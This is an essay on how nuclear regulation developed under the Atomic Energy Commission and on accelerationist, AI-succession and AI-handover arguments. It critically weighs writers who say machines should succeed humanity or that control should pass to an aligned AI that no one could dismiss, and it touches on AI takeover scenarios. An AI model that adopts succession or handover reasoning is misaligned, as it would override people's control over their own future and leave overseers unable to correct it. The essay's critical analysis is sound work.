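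The AEC's commissioners considered requiring laboratory scientists to clear their public statements in advance, but decided against it. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who had once taught Gofman, thought the agency should answer its critics openly. But a manager at Livermore made Tamplin cut material from a conference paper, and by July 1970 Tamplin had lost 11 of his 12 staff. The AEC blamed budget cuts. Walker has little sympathy for Gofman and Tamplin and thinks they treated opinions as facts, but concludes that the staff cuts were retaliation.

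Meanwhile, the AEC's own regulatory staff had proposed stricter limits than Gofman and Tamplin first requested. The commissioners agreed to a version of them in February 1970, but backed down when Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's chairman, threatened to withdraw his support for the agency. In June 1971 they overrode Holifield and proposed design targets about a hundred times lower than the existing limit for individuals. The change cost the industry little because most plants were already releasing less than 3 per cent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 per cent in gases. The public dispute had allowed the agency's experts to win support for stricter limits after their private efforts had failed.

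### Calvert Cliffs and the cooling tests

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' standards for everything except radiation, and to keep most environmental questions out of licensing hearings until March 1971. Three environmental groups sued over two reactors under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland.

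On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made "a mockery of the Act". The agency itself would have to weigh each plant's environmental harm against its benefits. The Supreme Court had deferred to a legislature's view of heredity in *Buck v. Bell*, but the Calvert Cliffs judges did not have to decide a scientific question, because Congress had already told agencies what to examine. Two reviews in Maryland had found that the Calvert Cliffs plant was unlikely to do the bay serious harm, and both reactors eventually opened.

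The ruling affected 83 reactors, and some forecasters expected licensing to stop for up to a year. Walker thinks the AEC would have faced less delay if it had obeyed the law at once. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, declined to appeal and told the industry that the agency would now act as "a referee serving the public interest".

The AEC's handling of its emergency cooling tests is less famous, but it is stronger evidence that promotion interfered with safety. If a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system is supposed to flood the hot core before it melts. In small-scale AEC tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the break that had let the cooling water out, and never reached the core. The model core was only 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail.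 But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee while Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for a new breeder reactor. The AEC had earlier moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the breeder. After the results became public, it had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days, in which its own experts contradicted one another.

### The 1974 split

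Congressional staff had studied the idea of separate agencies in the 1950s and advised against it, mainly because there were too few qualified people to staff a second one. By the early 1970s the industry was much larger and critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Nixon, however, wanted a separate agency because he hoped it would license reactors faster after the Arab oil embargo of 1973.

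According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), on October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission, and two new agencies opened on January 19, 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the other agency took over research and weapons. The NRC (2014) said in a blog post that the separation had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight", though the agency is probably biased in favor of its own founding.

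Independence did not immediately make the NRC vigilant. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments, and about half the reactor's core melted. Similar faults had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, compared with the roughly 8,000 the AEC had deliberately released at Hanford.

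### Did regulation make reactors too expensive?

Many advocates of faster progress, including today's accelerationists, draw the opposite lesson from this history. They think regulators after 1974 priced a clean and useful technology out of the market. The blog Atomic Insights says that many observers see the end of the AEC as a turning point for nuclear power. The argument is reasonable in principle, because the public blames a safety agency for accidents but not for the smoke from coal plants that keep running when a reactor is late. An executive of New York's electric utility made this complaint in 1971, when new environmental reviews threatened to delay a nearly finished reactor.

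American nuclear plants became slower and more expensive to build. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, and that by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. The cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after Three Mile Island.

The timing only partly fits the advocates' story. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiled costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Among American plants finished before the Three Mile Island accident, costs roughly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. The increase was well under way before the NRC existed. The early prices were also artificially low. General Electric agreed in 1963 to build a plant in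 New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money, and it and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts. Utilities then ordered reactors several times larger than any they had run. After 1973, electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the study selects its data and uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. If a plant costs $4 billion in labour and materials, spent evenly over construction, and the builder borrows at 8 per cent, the total with interest is about $4.9 billion for a five-year build and $6.6 billion for a twelve-year one. The objection weakens the study's optimistic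 conclusions about nuclear power, but it also helps the advocates, because delay is one of the main ways regulation raises costs.

France and South Korea controlled construction costs better than the United States did. According to Pielke, French builders finished a long series of similar reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and costs rose only modestly within the series. AEI's edition of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts South Korea's costs at $3,527 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 and $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997. The Korean figures come from the state-owned utility, and Koomey and his co-authors could not verify them, but only a large error could hide an increase on the American scale.

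France and South Korea each had one dominant, state-controlled utility that built standard designs repeatedly, whereas dozens of American utilities ordered plants of differing designs. Neither country had an independent regulator while it was building most of its reactors. The French safety office belonged to the industry ministry, and the Korean science ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of standard designs from that of friendlier regulators, though both probably kept costs down.

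Friendly regulation also had drawbacks. In 2012 South Korea shut down the two cheap reactors begun in 1997 after investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for replacement parts. Japan built its reactors in about 48 months on average and kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the operator, and Japan created a separate regulator in 2012. The official estimate for compensation and clean-up now exceeds 20 trillion yen.

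In the United States, the cost of restraint depended heavily on when it came. The tighter radiation targets were cheap because most plants already met them. The changes after Three Mile Island were expensive partly because about fifty reactors were half-built and crews had to redo finished work. The AEC had made such changes likely by routinely letting utilities start building before they had answered all the safety questions. Its haste therefore caused some of the costs that advocates blame on its successor, the NRC. Anyone designing an AI regulator could reduce similar costs by settling safety requirements before developers commit their money.

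## What accelerationists argue in their own writings

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), calls the effort to prevent the spread of civilian nuclear power "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society" of his lifetime. He fears that governments will repeat it with AI. His 2023 manifesto is probably the best-known accelerationist text. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks nobody controls technical progress, and the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who thinks thermodynamics shows that such progress is good.

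### Nick Land's runaway process

Land taught philosophy at Warwick University in England, where in the 1990s he co-founded a small group that mixed French theory with cyberpunk and rave culture. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he distinguishes two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct any drift in temperature. Capitalism, he argues, runs on positive feedback, in which trade and industry stimulate each other and the cycle keeps getting faster. In his account, capitalism has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

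Land also argues that acceleration shortens the time people have to think about it, so by the time they agree that they must do something, it will be too late. He is describing more than recommending, and his argument is hard to test. He writes that anything able to keep feeding acceleration will necessarily be capital, which makes part of his case true by definition. If someone points out that outsiders stopped the American plan to dig canals with nuclear explosives, Land can reply that nuclear digging was never part of the process.

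Different groups have used the word "accelerationism" to mean different things. The critic Benjamin Noys coined it as a term of disapproval. In 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams used it in a left-wing manifesto, hoping to keep the technology but abandon capitalism. Some violent white nationalists also use the word for their plan to hasten society's collapse. In *The No-Human Future*, Vincent Lê (2026) thinks both these extremists and the technology optimists have misunderstood it.

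### The argument from growth

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes mostly in short declarations beginning "We believe", so readers have to assemble the argument themselves. In its strongest form it runs roughly as follows:

1. Economic growth has produced most of the gains in human welfare, and only new technology can sustain growth indefinitely, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited.
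2. Knowledge of what is useful is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and no central body can collect it.
3. An authority that restrains technology will therefore often block things that would have saved lives, and few people will notice the deaths.
4. So central restraint does more harm than the risks it prevents.

The claim about growth is the strongest. Andreessen points to the Green Revolution, electric light and vaccines, and cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value they create. The claim about knowledge comes from Hayek, and some historical cases support it. Song Jian's population model left out what Chinese families wanted, and Stalin's planners ignored an engineer who knew how miners lived. Andreessen's belief in local knowledge also resembles James C. Scott's defence of practical knowledge against planners.

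But Hayek's argument works best for things that people buy. A price reflects what the buyer and seller know and want, but it leaves out harm to bystanders unless the law makes someone pay for it. Much of the important knowledge about AI is also concentrated rather than scattered, since developers know far more than anyone else about their unreleased models. And a regulator needs less knowledge to forbid a dangerous practice than a planner needs to run an industry.

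Andreessen goes furthest when he writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that preventing an AI that could have saved people is "a form of murder". If advanced AI would prevent ten million deaths a year (an invented figure), a five-year delay would mean 50 million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.625 percentage points. Someone who expects a cut of five points should therefore favour the delay, while someone who expects no cut, or who thinks governments would use the time to take control of AI themselves, should oppose it. Andreessen gives no estimate of the risk and lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society, so he assumes an answer to the most important question, which is how much a delay would reduce that risk.

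### Energy, entropy and ethics

Verdon worked on quantum computing at Google while posting anonymously on Twitter as Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has produced many of the people who worry about AI. That July, Verdon and a co-writer called bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in which they try to derive effective accelerationism's aims from physics.

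Verdon and bayeslord begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter under a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of it. They conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat life as one result of this tendency and intelligence as a faster version of it. They also describe companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources, and so count capitalism as a form of intelligence. In their view, regulators understand this system only through crude models and suppress the variety it needs to adapt. They therefore argue that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

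The physics is weaker than this suggests. England's work builds on a result about how hard a process is to reverse. If a sequence of events releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, it is about e^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as the same sequence running backwards, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. When *Q* is 10*kT*, the ratio is about 22,000. This ratio only compares an event with its reversal. How likely the event is compared with everything else that might have happened also depends on the starting point and on how fast each change can occur. Petrol in a sealed can would release a lot of heat by burning, but it can sit unburnt for years.

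Entropy is also a poor measure of what Verdon wants. A wildfire uses up a forest's free energy much faster than the living forest does, but he presumably prefers the forest. In a 2026 interview with Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, he said that what counts is energy used to sustain and grow civilisation. That measure is more sensible, but his preference for civilisation doesn't come from thermodynamics.

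He measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation using *P* watts scores (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, which gives it a score of 0.73. If machines killed everyone and then used a thousand times as much power as humanity does now, the score would rise to 1.03.

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we can't conclude what ought to happen from a description of what does happen unless we add a value. This would be true even if the physics were perfect. A reader commenting on the *Notes* made the point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

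Verdon's best reply is his slogan "accelerate or die", meaning that those who stop adapting lose to those who continue, so anyone who wants to survive should accelerate. This argument doesn't depend on a cosmic will, only on a wish to survive, which most people have. But it leaves open who or what survives. Verdon is content for ideas, genes or machines to carry on, and the *Notes* profess no particular allegiance to biological life, whereas most people want their children to survive. He also told Hsu that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, and that pain is just a noisy signal of danger. Evolution may well explain pain that way, but a patient with a harmless but agonising condition still has a good reason to want the pain to stop.

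The argument about variety has a similar gap. Verdon relies on a theorem by Ronald Fisher, the geneticist who sat on Britain's sterilisation committee, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. Selection works because the failures die and the others survive, so the theorem offers no reassurance about a failure that kills everyone. Hsu raised a version of this objection with Verdon, suggesting that worried people would accept plenty of variety if they could reduce the risk of the worst outcomes. Verdon replied that cutting the extremes also removes the great inventors' work. Sometimes it does, but some precautions still leave room for invention, as when a laboratory contains its viruses and uses them to make vaccines.

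### Markets, enemies and vetoes

Most of what these texts argue conflicts with Howard Scott's views. Scott wanted to abolish prices and put engineers in charge, whereas Andreessen trusts prices and lists central planning among his enemies, along with credentialed experts "playing God with everyone else's lives". The clearest similarity is the importance both sides give to energy. The Technocrats valued goods by it, Verdon ranks civilisations by it, and Andreessen wants to multiply everyone's supply a thousandfold. But the Technocrats meant to distribute energy equally, which neither Verdon nor Andreessen proposes.

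Critics see more similarity to the technocrats in how accelerationists treat disagreement. Verdon told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, much as Scott said that the price system was bound to collapse. Yet Verdon also believes that people steer the world towards whatever they expect, and he started a movement because he feared that pessimists would succeed in restricting AI. He can reconcile these views by saying that progress can be delayed but not stopped. In that case, a pause of ten or twenty years is possible, and he needs an argument that it would be bad.

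Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among its enemies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that he would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped before this list. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, objected to his claim to stand outside politics. Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also says that people who hold those ideas are suffering from resentment and need help to escape it, which gives him less reason to answer their arguments.

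Accelerationists answer the charge that nobody can refuse by saying that markets run on consent. Andreessen writes that a willing buyer meets a willing seller or the exchange "doesn't happen". That distinguishes markets from the corvée at Suez or a sterilisation order, but consent protects only the buyer and seller. A translator whose clients switch to AI had no part in that sale, and neither would anyone killed by a weapon that AI helped to design. Verdon openly says that people may decline to accelerate and that the others will leave them behind.

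Verdon comes closer than Andreessen to meeting the three-part test for subordinating welfare to technical progress. He measures success in technical terms, would give people no way to stop the process, and accepts some kinds of people gradually disappearing, though he wants to avoid "unnecessary suffering" along the way. Andreessen justifies technology on the grounds that it makes human lives longer and richer, and he mostly denies that anyone will lose out. He took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but insists that the machine "works for us", which is the opposite of Land's view.

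### The borrowing from Marinetti

Andreessen paraphrases what he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place" when he writes that beauty exists only in struggle and that technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". The source is the founding manifesto of Futurism, which the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published in 1909. Marinetti wrote the line about assault to describe poetry, and Andreessen substituted technology. He also lists Marinetti among his "patron saints".

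The Futurists wanted Italy to stop worshipping its past. They celebrated speed, cars and factories, proposed destroying museums and libraries, and praised war as the world's only hygiene. Marinetti founded a Futurist political party in 1918, allied it with Mussolini's new Fascist movement in 1919, and ran that autumn on Mussolini's list in Milan, which lost badly. He broke with the Fascists in 1920, largely because they were making peace with the monarchy and the Church. He returned once Mussolini was in power, accepted a place in the regime's academy, and stayed loyal until he died in 1944.

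In the October 2026 podcast episode *The Self-Interested Case for Techno-Optimism*, Strom-Olsen says Andreessen's manifesto has the look of 1920s Italian fascism. The tone is similar, since Andreessen also calls his side conquerors and apex predators. But the lines he borrowed from Marinetti are weak evidence of shared aims. Marinetti wrote them ten years before the Fascist movement existed, and in Russia the Futurist poet Vladimir Mayakovsky used a similar style to support the Bolsheviks. Andreessen left out the praise of war, and elsewhere in the manifesto he condemns authoritarianism and wants liberal democracies to be strong. His patron saints include Bertrand Russell, a socialist who went to prison for protesting against nuclear weapons, so he evidently doesn't endorse everything they stood for. Still, he knew he was quoting Marinetti, and the choice suggests that he enjoys provoking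 people and isn't much troubled by where Marinetti's politics led.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen within weeks in *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word essay. Buterin agrees that technology is wonderful and that delaying it does great harm, but argues that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves unique care. He therefore rejects Andreessen's assumption that AI will turn out as electric light and vaccines did.

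Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. In his view, a society that can defend itself easily has less need of a powerful ruler to keep it safe. He distrusts both accelerationists and their opponents because, as Unchained quotes him, too many of their plans involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

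Buterin's proposal to favour defensive technology answers the strongest accelerationist worry, that controlling AI would require a tyrant, without asking anyone to ignore the risks. Its main difficulty is that somebody must decide what counts as defensive. Vaccine research can produce knowledge about viruses that could help attackers, and an AI that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. Defence is also often unprofitable because the people it protects can't all be charged for it, so markets alone will supply too little. Buterin would need some public or charitable body to choose projects. Hayek's knowledge problem would apply to its choices too, though a body that only funds projects does less damage when it is wrong than one that can forbid them.

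Buterin and Verdon debated in March 2026. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents concentrated power and loss of control as the dangers that d/acc is meant to avoid. Verdon also fears concentrated power. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is one company or country getting far ahead of the rest, and he wants a right to own computing power modelled on the American right to bear arms. By May, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) were discussing "sanctuary technology", which would keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*.

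### Accelerationism after its success

Land now sounds even less optimistic than he did in 2017. In October 2025 he told Sobchak that "the acceleration isn't progress" and that people can move with the process but can't command it (*In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*). Andreessen appears to stand by his manifesto, since in January 2026 his firm reissued a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it approvingly.

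Verdon told Hsu that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now accepts a small amount of central control, comparable to a central bank setting one interest rate. He might eventually accept some AI regulation, but thinks it is best to have none until people understand how the technology works. The Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests that delaying safety rules can make them more expensive.

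The movement has become quieter. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, finds few accelerationists left, though he mainly means those who hoped technology would lead beyond capitalism. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says e/acc is mostly dead because AI became ordinary and believing in it no longer set anyone apart. A commenter suggested instead that e/acc faded because its members got the unregulated technology industry they wanted. Verdon claims victory, "at least for now". The number of people with "e/acc" in their profiles would therefore be a poor measure of the ideas' influence.

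### Manifestos and conduct

Verdon told Hsu that his own opinions lie somewhere between safety and unrestrained acceleration. He said that he wrote as an invented character, Beff Jezos, and took the position furthest from the prevailing one because he wanted to shift opinion and, through it, policy. Readers who take every Jezos post as a sincere belief will therefore overestimate how extreme Verdon is. They may still be right about the posts' effect, since his followers could not tell which parts he meant.

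Published aims have been a poor guide to conduct before. Saint-Simon's promise of general prosperity did not help the conscripts at Suez, and China's one-child "appeal" became an order. Outcomes depended much more on how much power the promoters had and on who could resist them.

A manifesto can still show which reasons a writer is willing to defend in public, and others can hold the writer to them. It is stronger evidence of sincerity when it argues against the writer's own interests. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Verdon's company, Extropic, is developing more efficient AI chips, so both could profit from the policies they recommend. Readers can't tell from the text whether the two men believe everything they wrote.

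When principle and advantage conflict, what accelerationists do can show which one motivates them. In 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz said they would support any candidate who backed their agenda for small technology companies, and they chose Donald Trump. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, doubts that policy was the reason. He points out that Andreessen has long sat on the board of Meta, which is not a small company, and that the two men complained at length that President Biden wouldn't meet them. But they could have wanted both the meeting and the policy, so this doesn't settle the matter. A harder test is whether Andreessen would oppose a law that shields AI companies in his own portfolio from competition, since he names monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture among his enemies in the manifesto.

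## What supporters of AI succession and of a handover argue

Verdon is content for machines to succeed humanity, but he spends little time defending the idea, which other writers argue for at length. A separate group favours a handover of control to AI, and critics often confuse the two positions. The essayist Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers in Silicon Valley, distinguished them in October 2026. As Parekh (2026) summarises him in *AI*, successionists think AI should rule the Earth even if it overrides human interests. Supporters of a handover put human interests first, and think aligned AI (AI whose aims match what people want) might serve them best if it were in control.

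People understandably confuse AI succession with a handover. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a Vox definition in which successionists want to "hand over the world" to AI even if humans go extinct. The two views differ on what should happen if an AI in charge decided that people were a waste of resources. A successionist who trusted its judgement should let it remove them, whereas a supporter of a handover would say that it had betrayed its purpose.

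### Arguments for succession since 1929

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal described a succession in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), a short book about the far future. He expected people to replace their bodies with machinery until little but the brain was left, and then to connect their brains to one another. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". Bernal assumed that many people would refuse to change. The transformed might leave the Earth to them, or run it as a human zoo so skilfully that the inhabitants never noticed. The successors he imagined began as people, and thinking machines played no part in his account.

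Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described machines as humanity's successors in *Mind Children* (1988). He believed that a person is a pattern and not the matter that carries it, so a machine could copy someone's brain piece by piece and the person would survive. Robots that weren't copies of anyone would still inherit human culture, and he regarded them as humanity's children. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He hoped that humans would first enjoy a long retirement, paid for by taxes on robot companies. The comparison with children makes this sound gentler than it is, because parents die of old age whether or not they have children, and few people think that a gifted child is a reason for the parents to die sooner.

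Larry Page, who co-founded Google, has never set out his view in print. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page argued with Elon Musk at a party, defending digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and calling Musk a "speciesist" for favouring carbon-based life over silicon-based life. Teslo (2026) says in *Handing over humanity* that Musk first took an interest in AI to fight Page's successionism. Tegmark's recollection is poor evidence of exactly what Page believes, though the accusation of speciesism is clear.

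Page borrowed the word from animal ethics, where the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Singer argues that a being's species is no reason to discount its suffering. Page therefore has a point, because if a machine could suffer, being made of silicon wouldn't justify mistreating it. But Singer asks for equal consideration of similar interests. He doesn't ask humans to give way to other species, and his principle would also forbid a superintelligence to discount human suffering.

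Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he gave four reasons to expect a succession: nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things gain power and resources over time. He said that the successors might be enhanced humans, and that people could choose to see AI as their offspring and be proud of it.

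Sutton's premise about power is doubtful because the most intelligent people rarely rule the others, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. His premise about government also gives his argument too little support, because rival powers can cooperate without a world government. In 1963, three of them agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Even if Sutton's forecast were sound, people would need a separate reason to welcome what it predicts.

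Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, tries to supply one. By a "worthy successor" he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025. In his view, a worthy AI would have to be conscious and able to keep expanding its powers. Faggella doubts that the current AI race will produce such a mind, and he has called for international coordination to slow it down. Belief in succession is therefore compatible with considerable restraint, though that restraint might end once someone claimed to have built a worthy successor.

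### Davis, Musk and the bootloader

Ginevra Davis gives the idea its most ambitious recent defence in *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine. Davis thinks humans may be a bootloader for superintelligence, like the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then stops. Silicon makes better computers than carbon, and digital minds would be far easier to copy and edit than brains. But carbon compounds can assemble themselves into living things, while silicon chips can't form on their own, so some carbon-based creature had to come first and build them.

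She then argues that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. She starts with purpose in the sense of function, as a finch's beak is for cracking nuts. She recognizes that function isn't enough, citing the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which humans learn that aliens bred them for food. This would explain why people exist, but hardly anyone would embrace it as their purpose. She concludes that the successor must also be good, and bets that it will be able to find out what goodness is. She reasons that if goodness is a real feature of the universe, silicon minds should be able to discover it, and if it isn't, nothing ever mattered and humans lose nothing by disappearing.

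Most people would reject that choice. They think that their children's lives matter whether or not a distant machine would agree, and they don't need to settle the metaphysics to think so. A mind might also discover what is good and not care about it. Davis herself says that indifference would be enough for AI to destroy people, as builders destroy ant colonies.

She also describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind. In 1996, when he was 17, he called building superintelligence the "Interim Meaning of Life" because he thought a superintelligence was more likely than any human to discover what was right and do it. By about 2005 he had decided that it would pursue whatever goals its makers had given it, however senseless, and he became the best-known opponent of building it. Davis attributes the change to a loss of faith in meaning, but someone can believe firmly in right and wrong and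 still doubt that intelligence makes a mind good.

Musk has changed in the other direction. Davis quotes Musk hoping in 2014 that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and saying in April 2025 that they increasingly appeared to be just that. According to Teslo, Musk wrote in October 2026 that humanity would have met "a great success condition" if superintelligence went on to reach other stars. He continued to warn about AI's dangers, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

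Teslo thinks Musk has made peace with the possibility that humanity will disappear. Musk's words could have a milder meaning, since superintelligence could spread to the stars while people stayed alive on Earth. He may also have been making the best of something he considers unavoidable, but even then, he no longer describes it as a misfortune.

### From greater value to giving way

Although these writers differ, most of them rely on some version of the following argument:

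1. The things that make a life valuable, such as awareness, understanding and joy, don't depend on its being made of carbon.
2. AI could have far more of them than humans do.
3. A future that contains more of them is better, whoever has them.
4. If humans keep control, or keep using resources that AI could use, the future will contain less of them.
5. Therefore humans should give way.

The premise about carbon is plausible, though some philosophers think consciousness requires a living body. The next premise is only that AI *could* have these things. Davis is careful to write that "something else could exist" that would be better than people. It doesn't follow that the systems companies are building will be better than people, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine is conscious.

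When a decision can't be reversed, this uncertainty is a reason to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human future is worth 1, and an AI future is worth 10 if the AI is conscious and 0 if it isn't. If the odds are even, handing over now is worth 5 on average. If humans first find out whether the AI is conscious, they can choose the AI future if it is and keep their own if it isn't, which is worth 5.5 on average. A 1 per cent chance that a catastrophe ends civilisation while they wait only lowers this to about 5.4. The delay itself loses very little on the timescale that successionists like to use, since a century is one ten-millionth of a billion years.

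A successionist could reply that we may never know whether machines have experiences, or that humans would refuse to step aside whatever the answer was. But if we can never know, stepping aside would gamble with everyone's life. And anyone who complains that humans would refuse is objecting to their having a veto over their own replacement.

The fourth premise assumes that humans and AI must compete, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the universe. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI civilisation could leave people the whole planet and give up almost nothing. Torres considers coexistence implausible because powerful successors would see humans as useless and in the way. That may well be true of some AI systems, but it doesn't give humans a reason to agree. An AI that would kill billions of people for so little sunlight also doesn't seem morally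 superior to humans.

Even without competition, successionists need to defend the step from "better" to "should replace". The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Parents feel this way about their children. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value can dismiss the feeling as a bias, but then has to accept that any group of people should make way for a happier or cleverer one. Few successionists say they want that, and this implication reminds critics of eugenics.

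Davis clearly meets two parts of the test for subordinating welfare to technical progress. She accepts that progress may lead to human extinction, and she writes that "the die has been cast", which leaves no one able to veto it. She fits the part about technical measures less well, because she wants the successor to be good and trusts that great intelligence will make it good. She is a magazine editor, so she has no relevant conduct to examine. Page and Musk have run companies that build AI, and what they have done is better evidence than an argument at a party or a post.

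### Alexander's case for a handover

The title of Alexander's essay, "Against Against Handover", suggests that it defends the idea against critics more than it campaigns for it. Parekh lists five versions of handover: Kemalist AI, President Claude (named after Anthropic's AI), Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Some of the names suggest how much power the AI would have. "Night watchman state" is an old term for a state that only protects people from force and fraud. "Kemalist" refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Its army later removed governments that it thought had strayed from his principles.

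The last version goes furthest, and Teslo believes it is the one Alexander prefers. She quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity, by asking it to arrange things as it saw fit.

His comparison of government to a service provider makes the idea less strange. A water company's customers want clean water and don't ask to run the pumps. If government is like that, people should care about how well it works rather than who runs it. Most have almost no influence anyway, since a single vote hardly ever decides an election, and they already leave many decisions to judges and central bankers.

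But the customers of a water company can complain to a regulator or sue, and the company doesn't command the police. Millions of votes together can also stop a government, even if each one means little. Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi in 1977 after officials had sterilised millions, and fear of the voters kept British ministers from legalising sterilisation. The comparison works for a handover that people can cancel, but not for the fifth version, in which no one could dismiss the provider.

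In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill objected even to a perfect despot. He argued that people with no share in running their affairs would lose the habit of thinking about them, however well the ruler looked after them. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, expresses a similar distaste, although he counts Alexander as a role model. He describes the future in an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as replacement by "loving, paternalistic intelligences". Someone who would rather be comfortable than in charge may not mind this, but a handover would also make the choice for people who would rather be in charge.

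### The AI 2040 proposal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario by six writers on AI safety, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race to build superintelligence would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new one describes how governments might avoid both. In a launch post of the same name, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of".

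In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make all AI research public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also accept what the project calls mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, in which each can destroy the other's computing power if the deal fails. According to the podcast summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the extra decade goes into solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible.

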